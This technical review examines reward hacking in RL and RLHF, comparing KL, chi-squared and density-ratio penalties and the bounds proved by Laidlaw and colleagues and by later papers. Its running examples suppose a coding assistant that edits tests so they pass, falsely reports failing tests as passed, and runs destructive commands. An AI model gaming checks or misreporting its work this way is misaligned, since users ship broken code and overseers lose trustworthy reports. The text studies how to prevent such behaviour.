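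A bad rule for merging states does more damage in a penalty than in a comparison of actions. Wrongly merging two situations makes the comparison noisier, but in a penalty it can completely hide a change in behaviour. The dialogue agents in *Not Every User Says It All* write their own state records before each action. For comparing actions, these records don't need to be correct as long as the agent makes the same mistake each time. If a penalty used them, training could lower the penalty by changing what the agent writes in its record instead of what it does.

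If the merged state contains only what the reward already checks, the penalty will miss the same changes as the proxy reward. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), for example, tests check the environment at the end of the session, but not how the agent got there. A penalty limited to what these tests check would not detect other unwanted changes, which are the kind it is supposed to limit.

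The user's beliefs are one thing that a penalty on repository states is likely to miss. Suppose that in sessions where the tests fail, the reference policy reports that they passed 2% of the time, and training raises this to 50%. The action KL for the report is 1.27 nats, but the repository is the same whether the report is true or false, so the penalty on repository states is zero, as it is for the switch between reading commands. The user may still release broken code because of the false reports.

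An occupancy penalty on repository states also doesn't capture side effects outside the recorded state. The assistant might upload a private file, send an email or leave a program running on another machine, all without changing the repository. The order of two fixes barely affects the penalty because the difference soon disappears. For the same reason, it would penalise an assistant only slightly for switching off an access check for one turn and then restoring it, even if someone could exploit the gap.

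In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) describe a similar limitation in single-turn training. They train a model to match expert answers on eight features: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the proportions of five topics, and length. Their method cannot distinguish answers with the same feature values, so it aligns the model only on the properties those features capture. If the feature map kept the whole response, the method would again compare complete responses.

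A measured distance between states can be uninformative if it is based on crude features. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and compared its partial answers before and after training, using simple features of their wording. Two training methods gave almost identical distances (0.01093 and 0.01092), but the model kept 83% of its original performance on two unrelated benchmarks with one method and 95% with the other. Nie attributes this gap in performance to where each method's training text came from, though the crude features may also have hidden a real difference in distance. The experiments were small and did not involve tools.

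Developers can reduce these omissions by recording more in the state, but they lose some of the benefit of merging. If the state includes the whole disk, it may contain a log of every command, and the penalty then applies to switching between equivalent reading commands. If the state includes the dialogue, to capture what the user has been told, the penalty also applies to every change of phrasing. Adding to the state never lowers the KL divergence, and once the state contains the full history, the penalty is again the discounted sum of the action KLs.

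## The argument that action penalties cannot guarantee improvement

Developers would benefit from knowing that a policy with a good penalised score has not lost true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove such a guarantee for the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures. They also prove that no penalty on the averaged action divergence can provide one. The second proof depends on the averaging, so it leaves open what a summed action penalty can guarantee.

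### Proxies that track the true reward on familiar behaviour

The argument starts from Laidlaw and colleagues' suggestion that designers choose a proxy reward by picturing typical behaviour and picking a reward that matches their aims there. In one of their test environments, a few autonomous cars share a highway with human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and uses average speed as the proxy. In ordinary human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But the autonomous cars can raise the average speed by blocking an on-ramp, which keeps the highway clear while the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely.

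To make this precise, let $R$ be the true reward and $\tilde R$ the proxy. We subtract from each reward its average under the reference policy and divide by its standard deviation there:

$$Z(s,a) = \frac{R(s,a) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}, R)}{\sigma_R}, \qquad \tilde Z(s,a) = \frac{\tilde R(s,a) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}, \tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}.$$

The proxy is $r$-correlated with the true reward if

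$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\tilde Z(s,a)\, Z(s,a)\big] = r > 0.$$

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, taken over the reference policy's occupancy measure. A policy optimised for such a proxy is reward hacking if $J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)$.

The definition does not limit the proxy's error on behaviour that the reference policy never shows. Laidlaw and colleagues consider this an advantage over earlier definitions. One required the proxy to be equivalent to the true reward up to scaling, and another required the two rewards to stay within a fixed distance of each other everywhere. Average speed in the on-ramp example meets neither requirement, although it was a sensible choice of proxy.

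Learned rewards can meet the definition too. If a reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most $\varepsilon$ times the true reward's variance, then $r$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$. RLHF reward models usually learn from comparisons and do not minimise this error directly, so a developer can't determine $r$ from the training loss.

Suppose that of every nine responses from the coding assistant's reference policy, four are correct fixes, four are wrong fixes and one edits the test. The proxy is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the code works. The test passes 5/9 of the time and the code works 4/9 of the time. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.8, and it would be 1 if the policy never edited the test.

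### A lower bound on the true reward

Let $G$ be the trained policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in units of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$, and let $\chi^2$ stand for $\chi^2(\mu_\pi \parallel \mu_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues is

$$\frac{J(\pi,R) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The proof looks at $D = \tilde Z - rZ$, the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for. Under the reference policy, $D$ has a mean of 0. We can therefore subtract $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ from $\mu_\pi$ without changing the average of $D$ and then apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

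$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[D] = \sum_{s,a} \Big(\sqrt{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}\; D\Big)\left(\frac{\mu_\pi - \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\sqrt{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}}\right) \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}[D^2]\;\chi^2}.$$

The sum of the squares of the second factor is $\sum (\mu_\pi-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})^2/\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is another way to write the chi-squared divergence. For the first factor, both normalised rewards have variance 1 and their correlation is $r$, so

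$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}[D^2] = 1 - 2r^2 + r^2 = 1 - r^2.$$

The left-hand side, $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[D]$, is $G$ minus $r$ times the normalised change in true reward. Rearranging gives the theorem.

For example, if the proxy gain is 0.9, the chi-squared divergence is 1 and $r = 0.8$, the bound is $(0.9 - 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375$, so the true reward must have risen by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If $r = 0.4$ instead, the bound is $(0.9 - 0.917)/0.4 \approx -0.04$, so the true reward may have fallen slightly.

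A weak proxy makes a positive bound harder to reach, although the factor $1/r$ is larger. Applying Cauchy-Schwarz to $\tilde Z$ alone shows that $G$ can't exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the bound is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}\,(1-\sqrt{1-r^2})/r$. With a chi-squared divergence of 1, this limit is 0.5 for $r = 0.8$ and 0.21 for $r = 0.4$.

Multiplying the bound by constants and dropping terms that don't depend on the policy gives an objective for training:

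$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \parallel \mu_{\mathrm{ref}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

Any policy that scores higher on this objective than the reference policy has also improved the true reward.

We can try this on the coding assistant, treating each response as a single action. The table compares three trained policies whose responses always pass the test, so each has a proxy gain of 0.89.

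| Trained policy | Correct fix | Edited test | $\chi^2$ | Bound | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always edits the test | 0% | 100% | 8.00 | −1.00 | −0.89 |
| Replaces every wrong fix with a correct one | 89% | 11% | 0.89 | +0.41 | +0.89 |
| Scales up correct fixes and test edits equally | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | +0.45 | +0.72 |

The hack and real progress earn the same proxy reward, but their chi-squared divergences clearly differ. However, the policy in the last row maximises the bound, and it edits the test almost twice as often as the reference policy. Because the proxy gives correct fixes and edited tests the same score, the way to pass every test with the smallest divergence from the reference policy is to scale up both in proportion. The guarantee concerns the total true reward, so a policy can satisfy it while exploiting the proxy more than before.

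### Where the bound is no help

A policy may improve the true reward even if the bound is never positive. Lemma A.3 of Laidlaw and colleagues gives an example, for every $r$ between 0 and 1, in which some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards but no policy that meets the theorem's conditions has a positive bound.

The example uses $r = 0.4$ and has two prompts. On the more common prompt, the reference policy chooses the better of two responses 60% of the time. On the other, it always gives the same response, which has an average true reward and a very low proxy reward. Always choosing the better response to the common prompt raises the true reward by 0.69 standard deviations, yet the bound is −0.89.

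The difficulty comes from variation between prompts, which lowers the correlation and makes the proxy gain look small even though the policy can't choose its prompts. In single-turn training, we can subtract the reference policy's average reward on each prompt from both rewards without changing any comparison between policies. In this example, this raises the correlation to 1, and the bound then equals the actual gain of 0.69. A developer could therefore get a stronger guarantee from the same proxy by measuring the correlation within prompts. This is harder over several turns, because the policy influences which states it reaches.

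More encouragingly, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every $r$, there is a problem in which the bound can be positive and maximising it gives the best possible policy for the true reward. They offer no general test for telling the two situations apart and rely on experiments instead.

The theorem also requires the trained policy to stay within the reference policy's support, that is, never to do anything the reference policy would never do. A language model gives some probability to every token, so this condition holds unless the sampling method cuts off unlikely tokens. But even when it holds, the guarantee is of little use if training is meant to teach the model something the reference policy almost never does. Suppose training raises a behaviour from one response in a million to one in ten. This alone adds about 10,000 to the chi-squared divergence. With $r = 0.8$, the bound is then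 positive only if the proxy reward has risen by more than 60 standard deviations.

Finally, $\lambda$ depends on $r$, and $r$ depends on the true reward. In the earlier numerical example, a developer who believes that $r$ is 0.8 when it is really 0.4 would report a guaranteed gain where none exists. Assuming the worst doesn't solve the problem, because $\lambda$ approaches $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ as $r$ approaches 0. Since $G$ never exceeds $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, no policy can then score higher than the reference policy. The objective still protects against hacking, but it can't be used to confirm any improvement.

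### A counterexample for averaged action penalties

Theorem A.5 of Laidlaw and colleagues covers objectives of the form

$$\sigma_{\tilde R}\,G - g\big(\bar D_f\big), \qquad \bar D_f = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu_\pi}\Big[D_f\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the proxy gain before normalisation, and $\bar D_f$ is the averaged action divergence. $D_f$ can be any $f$-divergence with a continuous $f$, including KL and chi-squared, and $g$ any strictly increasing function with $g(0)=0$. Choosing $g(x) = \beta x$ gives the usual penalty with a coefficient, but $g$ can also be a square root. For any such $D_f$ and $g$, and any $r$ between 0 and 1, by the theorem there is a decision problem with an $r$-correlated proxy and a policy that has a positive objective but a lower true reward than the reference policy.

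The problem has four states, and both rewards depend only on the state. The table gives the share of discounted time in each state for $r = 0.8$ and a discount factor close to 1.

| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Reference | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | 0.050 | 0.067 |

An episode that starts in state 1, 2 or 4 stays there. In state 3, the policy can stay or move permanently to state 4. We can think of state 3 as a repository with intact tests and a low score, and state 4 as one with tampered tests and a high score. The rewards are correlated because they agree in states 1 and 2.

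The reference policy moves from state 3 to state 4 with probability $1-\gamma$ per step, and the trained policy does so with probability $2(1-\gamma)$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, both probabilities shrink towards 0, so the two action distributions become almost identical. But the effective episode length also grows, so doubling the probability still changes the share of time the policy spends in each state by about the same amount. The proxy reward rises by about 0.033, and the true reward falls by the same amount.

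The table below gives the figures for the KL divergence and $r = 0.8$. The last two columns give the coefficient at which the penalty cancels the proxy gain.

| $\gamma$ | Proxy gain | Averaged action KL | Summed action KL | Coefficient needed (averaged) | Coefficient needed (summed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.032 | 0.00151 | 0.0151 | 21 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.033 | 0.000131 | 0.0131 | 254 | 2.5 |
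| 0.999 | 0.033 | 0.0000129 | 0.0129 | 2,584 | 2.6 |

A coefficient of 100 on the averaged KL would rule out this policy at $\gamma = 0.9$ but not at $\gamma = 0.99$. For any coefficient, there is a discount factor at which the penalty fails to rule out the policy. By contrast, the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures approaches 0.011 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The penalty in the objective from Theorem 5.1 is then $0.6 \times \sqrt{0.011} \approx 0.063$, which is almost twice the proxy gain.

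Laidlaw and colleagues fix the penalty function $g$ before they choose the discount factor, whereas a developer normally knows the discount factor, or the length of a session, when setting the coefficient. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a penalty that grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, as the summed action penalty does. It proves that a bad case exists, so a positive objective alone is not evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show how often training with an averaged penalty leads to such a policy.

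### What a summed penalty can guarantee

The last column of the table levels off. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the summed action KL approaches

$$\frac{1-r}{6}\,(2\log 2 - 1),$$

while the proxy gain approaches $(1-r)/6$. The coefficient needed is therefore $1/(2\log 2 - 1) \approx 2.59$, whatever the correlation, and a coefficient above about 2.6 blocks this policy at every discount factor. This limit is a calculation from the construction of Laidlaw and colleagues and does not appear in their paper.

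It doesn't follow that a coefficient of 2.6 is safe, even in this four-state problem. Suppose the trained policy moves to state 4 at $c$ times the reference rate instead of twice the rate. For $\gamma$ close to 1, the coefficient needed to cancel the proxy gain is

$$\frac{c-1}{c\log c - c + 1}.$$

This is 2.6 for $c = 2$, but 10.6 for $c = 1.2$ and 20.7 for $c = 1.1$. With a coefficient of 10, a policy that tampers 20% more often than the reference policy still has a positive objective, even though its true reward is lower. Near the reference policy, halving the change halves the proxy gain but cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter. So for any coefficient, there is a small harmful change whose proxy gain exceeds its penalty. Raising the coefficient reduces the damage, from 0.033 at $c = 2$ to 0.009 at $c = 1.2$, but does not eliminate it.

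An occupancy KL penalty with a fixed coefficient has the same weakness, and so does a chi-squared penalty without the square root. The square root in the objective from Theorem 5.1 keeps the penalty from shrinking faster than the proxy gain.

We can get a guarantee for the summed action KL by taking its square root and adding an assumption. Let $B$ be the difference between the largest and smallest values of $\tilde Z - rZ$, and let $K$ be the summed action KL. Replacing Cauchy-Schwarz with Pinsker's inequality in the proof of Theorem 5.1, and using the fact that the occupancy KL is at most $K$, gives

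$$\frac{J(\pi,R) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(G - B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}K}\right).$$

This is consistent with Theorem A.5. $K$ equals $\bar K/(1-\gamma)$, where $\bar K$ is the averaged action KL, so the penalty as a function of $\bar K$ changes with the discount factor.

The guarantee is weaker than the chi-squared one because $B$ depends on the largest difference between the two rewards on any behaviour, whereas the chi-squared guarantee depends only on the average squared error on the reference policy's behaviour. A high correlation does not make $B$ small, since the rewards may differ greatly on behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows. If the difference is unbounded, the guarantee disappears, which is also why a KL penalty can fail in a single step.

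A guarantee doesn't require a merged state either. With full-history states, a program can estimate the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures from the two models' action probabilities alone, and Theorem 5.1 still applies. Unlike the penalties in Theorem A.5, which average a separate divergence for each step, this divergence multiplies the action ratios across a session. Its drawback is that it grows rapidly with session length.

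### Preparing for every reward with the same correlation

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) accept the correlated-proxy definition but object to how Laidlaw and colleagues use it. Proxies often come from noisy or limited data, so their exact relation to the true reward is uncertain. They argue that an algorithm that optimises one fixed proxy with a penalty has only a weak guarantee against the worst true reward consistent with the same correlation. They instead train directly against that worst case.

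Their max-min method considers every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy. For each policy, it finds the reward function in this set that gives the policy the lowest return, and it then looks for the policy whose lowest return is highest. After normalisation, any reward in the set has the form

$$Z = r\tilde Z + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;W,$$

where $W$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. The proxy part contributes $rG$ to the policy's return. An adversary can choose $W$ freely, and by Cauchy-Schwarz the lowest value its average can take is $-\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}$. The worst-case change in true reward is therefore

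$$rG - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}.$$

This bound is at least as high as that of Theorem 5.1, because it is the exact minimum over the set. For a proxy gain of 0.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, it is 0.46 rather than 0.375 when $r = 0.8$, and both bounds are about −0.04 when $r = 0.4$. Both are positive under the same condition, $G^2 > (1-r^2)\chi^2$ with a positive proxy gain, so the max-min method can rank policies differently but can't guarantee an improvement that Theorem 5.1 doesn't. For the coding assistant, it also chooses the policy that edits the test 20% of the time.

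Liu and colleagues compared their method with Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO, not to be confused with Odds Ratio Preference Optimization), the algorithm that Laidlaw and colleagues built on Theorem 5.1. Liu and colleagues used the same five tasks as Laidlaw and colleagues: simulations of highway traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing, a gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes, and single-turn RLHF. Outside RLHF, ORPO estimates the ratio between the two policies' occupancy measures with a network trained to distinguish their behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that the original code trained this network too little, so they also tested ORPO with the network trained for longer.

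Each cell below gives the true reward followed by the worst-case reward. The reference policy scores 0 on both.

| Task | ORPO | ORPO, longer network training | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 / −19,600 | 10.3 / −13,500 | 12.7 / −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 / −5,310,000 | 1.18 / −4,460,000 | 1.25 / −63 |
| Insulin | 6,000 / −27.5 | 6,300 / −8.8 | 6,300 / −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.28 / −1.51 | 4.00 / −1.09 | 4.56 / −1.37 |
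| RLHF | 8.30 / −1.84 | not needed | 5.38 / −0.10 |

The max-min method optimises worst-case reward and, as expected, has the best worst-case reward on four of the five tasks. Results on true reward are mixed. ORPO does better on traffic, tomatoes and RLHF, so protecting against the worst case can lower performance when the true reward is less adverse. Training the network for longer also improved ORPO's worst case, which suggests that part of its original weakness came from the estimates, but it increased the running time on the insulin task from about 7 hours to 37.

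All the worst-case figures are negative, even though they leave out behaviour that the reference policy never showed. Every trained policy therefore scored below the reference policy on the measure that is supposed to guarantee improvement. Most of them still improved the true reward, but the guarantee can't explain those gains. The large negative values suggest that a correlation on the reference policy's behaviour is very weak evidence about the true reward once a policy has moved away from that behaviour.

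More knowledge about the true reward narrows the set of rewards it could be. Liu and colleagues tested a linear version that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights. Its worst-case reward, over rewards built from the proxy's features, was positive on both tasks where they tried it (0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic). When they allowed features of the true reward that the proxy leaves out, such as commute time and the political cost of restrictions, the worst case fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The linear assumption therefore gives a guarantee only if the designer has listed every feature that matters.

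The choice of $r$ had a large effect. Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies with nine values of $r$, from 0.1 to 0.9, on each task except RLHF. In 23 of the 36 cases, the true reward ended below that of the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. On traffic, only the policies trained with 0.3 and 0.4 beat the reference policy, while on the insulin task, only those trained with 0.7 or more did.

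The same experiments include ORPO with the coefficient that Theorem 5.1 gives for each value of $r$. In the tomato gridworld, its true reward was between 0.11 and 0.84 at all nine values, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy on the same scale. The theorem guarantees an improvement only when the bound is positive, and the worst-case rewards were negative too, so these results are consistent with it. Training in this task started from a random policy instead of the reference policy, and it evidently never reached a policy with a positive bound. With the original authors' recommended settings, ORPO reached 9.10.

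Developers would need to choose $r$ without seeing the true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that Laidlaw and colleagues picked the coefficient that gave the highest true reward, which is impossible in real use. Liu and colleagues' own rule is to pick the $r$ with the best worst-case reward. The rule selected 0.9 on the insulin task, although 0.8 gave a clearly better true reward. In the tomato gridworld, they used 0.4, even though six of the other eight values had a better worst-case reward. The policy trained with 0.4 had the highest true reward and spent the least time in situations new to the reference policy.

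They also suggest estimating $r$ directly, by getting true-reward labels for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and calculating a confidence interval. If 100 independent labels gave a correlation of 0.8, the standard 95% interval would run from about 0.72 to 0.86. With the lower end in place of 0.8, the Theorem 5.1 bound would drop from 0.375 to 0.28 for a proxy gain of 0.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 1. The labels would have to measure what the designer really values, so for a coding assistant, people would need to check whether the code works instead of whether the tests pass.

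## KL, chi-squared and limits on the density ratio

Theorem 5.1 uses chi-squared instead of KL and occupancy measures instead of action distributions, and the two changes address different failures. A KL penalty can stay small despite a large loss of true reward, even in a single response, where action distributions and occupancy measures give the same penalty. Penalising chi-squared guards against such losses, as does limiting the density ratio (the trained policy's probability for an outcome divided by the reference policy's). But chi-squared and the density ratio both grow so fast with the number of turns that they are hard to use on long sessions.

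### How KL fails in a single response

Suppose the coding assistant's reference policy suggests a command that wipes the user's disk in one response in a million. Training raises this to one in a thousand and leaves the relative frequencies of all other responses unchanged. The density ratio for the destructive response is 1,000, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.001 \log 1000 + 0.999 \log\frac{0.999}{0.999999} \approx 0.006 \text{ nats},$$

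$$\chi^2 = 0.001 \times 1000 + 0.999 \times \frac{0.999}{0.999999} - 1 \approx 0.998.$$

Suppose the true reward has a variance of 1 under the reference policy, all of it due to this response. If the response has a one-in-a-million probability, it must be about 1,000 points worse than the others. Making it a thousand times as common lowers the average true reward by 0.999, or almost one standard deviation.

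The Cauchy-Schwarz limit on the proxy gain also applies to the true reward, so the average of a reward with unit variance can't change by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. For any two policies, some reward reaches this limit. Chi-squared therefore measures the worst possible loss directly. KL does not, as we can see by making the response rarer:

| Reference | Trained | KL | Chi-squared | Largest loss, in standard deviations |
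|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.036 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0059 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0008 | 0.9998 | 0.9999 |

The square root of KL also shrinks towards zero, so using it instead doesn't help. Pinsker's inequality still holds, but the bound it gives depends on the full range of the true reward. For the middle row, it only limits the loss to at most 54 standard deviations.

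Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the KL penalty on an outcome grows linearly with the log-ratio, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially with it. For the destructive response, the log-ratio is 6.9 and the ratio is 1,000.

A developer could try to compensate with a larger KL coefficient, but this also restricts useful learning. Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores the destructive response 1 and every other response to that prompt 0. On another prompt, it correctly scores right answers 1 and wrong ones 0, and the reference policy is right 10% of the time. The best policies under each penalty are:

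| Penalty | Coefficient | Right answers | Destructive responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.2% |
| KL | 0.417 | 55% | 11 in a million |
| Chi-squared | 0.05 | 100% | 11 in a million |

KL allows the same maximum density ratio for common and rare responses. Chi-squared can allow a fairly common response to dominate the policy's output while keeping a very rare one rare. However, it would limit a rare response just as strongly if that response were the only good one.

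### When the proxy's errors have heavy tails

The destructive response was dangerous because its true reward was extreme. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that extreme values in the proxy reward can also make a KL penalty fail. The proxy there is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

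A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$, written $\bar F(t)$, shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$. For any heavy-tailed proxy with a finite average, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. To construct one, we choose a high score $t$ and raise the probability of exceeding it from $\bar F(t)$ to $c/t$, scaling down everything else. This raises the average proxy reward by about $c$ or more, at a cost of roughly

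$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence approaches zero as $t$ increases. The table shows the divergence for $c = 10$ with a heavy tail, $1/t^3$, and a light tail, $e^{-t}$.

| Score $t$ | New probability of exceeding $t$ | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

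Kwa and colleagues extend this to language models, assuming that each token leads to exactly one next state and that the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true reward is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero also keeps its average near the reference policy's. The policy then earns an enormous proxy reward but is no better than the starting model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. It differs slightly from reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, because the true reward need not fall below its starting level.

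These results don't assume that the error is independent of the true reward, but the paper's reassuring result does. If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL coefficient shrinks.

Kwa and colleagues point out that an occupancy KL has the same weakness. Changing the divergence helps more than switching to occupancy measures. By Cauchy-Schwarz, a small chi-squared divergence prevents a large gain in any proxy with finite variance, even if its tail is heavy. The policy in the first row of the table has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000, so a tight chi-squared limit would exclude it. But if the proxy's variance is infinite, as with a tail of $1/t^{1.5}$, even a small chi-squared divergence can allow a large gain. A cap on the density ratio works as long as the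 proxy's average is finite, because under a cap of $M$ the policy can raise the average of a non-negative quantity at most $M$-fold.

The theorem may not apply to existing reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method for finding adversarial prompts. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward. The search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, so it can't rule out extreme scores elsewhere.

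They also doubt that training would find the catastrophic policies, which are only one family of high-scoring policies. They think the proxy reward and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, perhaps along with the true reward. The problem can't arise if the reward is bounded, as when it is 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing. The disk-wiping example can still occur, because its extreme value is in the true reward.

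Light-tailed errors don't make a reward model safe either. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that the true reward falls under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to errors that depend on the true reward. For instance, suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre answers, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

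### What chi-squared guarantees from a fixed set of comparisons

In RLHF, the reward model's errors come partly from limited data. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues study the offline case, in which the developer has $n$ human comparisons between pairs of the reference policy's responses and can't collect more. They use the coverage coefficient

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = 1 + \chi^2(\pi \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

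(Their chi-squared divergence is half the usual one, so they write this as $1 + 2D_{\chi^2}$.) The coefficient measures how well the data covers the responses a policy would give. If the reward model's mean squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ on the reference policy's responses, its average error on the policy $\pi$ is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$. For a policy with a coefficient of 9, the average error can therefore be up to three times the root-mean-square error the developer measured on the reference policy's responses. No function of KL alone gives such a limit.

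Their algorithm, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), modifies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO relies on the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty reveals the reward: up to a constant for each prompt, the reward is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It adjusts the policy until these implied rewards fit people's choices. χPO does the same with

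$$\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right), \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z.$$

The $z$ comes from a chi-squared penalty and the logarithm from a KL penalty. With the chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy can give some responses zero probability, and the formula relating the policy to the reward would then fail. The KL term keeps every probability positive. χPO also clips the difference between two implied rewards.

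Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the comparisons imply that one response has a reward 1 higher than another, whose probability is the same as under the reference policy. DPO would make the better response 22,026 times as likely as under the reference policy, and χPO would make it 8.8 times as likely. More generally, if rewards range from 0 to $R_{\max}$, the density ratio can grow like $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ under KL but only like $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$ under the mixed KL and chi-squared penalty.

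The main theorem compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi^*$. With a suitable $\beta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V_{\max}\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the algorithm can choose from, $V_{\max}$ limits the differences between implied rewards, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. If the reference policy answers correctly 10% of the time, a policy that is always correct has a coefficient of 10, and matching it takes about ten times as much data as matching the reference policy. The reference policy has a coefficient of 1, so with enough data χPO can't produce a policy much worse than the reference. The data DPO needs grows instead with the largest coefficient of any policy it could choose. Huang and colleagues construct an example in which every $\beta$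 makes DPO either overoptimise or stay too close to the reference policy.

The best $\beta$ depends on $C^{\pi^*}$, which the developer doesn't know. Choosing $\beta$ without knowing $C^{\pi^*}$ still gives a guarantee, but one that depends on $C^{\pi^*}$ squared, so a coefficient of 10 would require a hundred times the data. The algorithm must also be able to represent the best policy under the mixed penalty, and people's choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one response to another depend on the difference between their rewards. Huang and colleagues prove that without such a reward, no algorithm can achieve a guarantee that depends only on $C^{\pi^*}$.

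For reward hacking, the most important assumption is that people's choices are based on the true reward. The theorem protects against misjudging that reward from too few comparisons. If people consistently prefer code that looks right to code that works, more comparisons won't correct the error. Theorem 5.1 does allow for such an error, as long as the proxy and true rewards are correlated on the reference policy's behaviour.

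### Limits on support and on the density ratio

A developer can forbid behaviour that is absent from the reward model's training data, instead of penalising large ratios. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this token by token. It estimates that data's next-token distribution, which it calls the behaviour policy. A token is supported if the behaviour policy gives it a probability above zero after the text so far.

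One study tested whether support predicts the reward model's accuracy, using a stronger model's preferences as the correct answers. It collected responses from throughout RLHF training and paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt. The reward model's accuracy was 75.9% on pairs with fully supported responses and 58.1%, not far above chance, where responses contained unsupported tokens. The share of unsupported responses grew during training.

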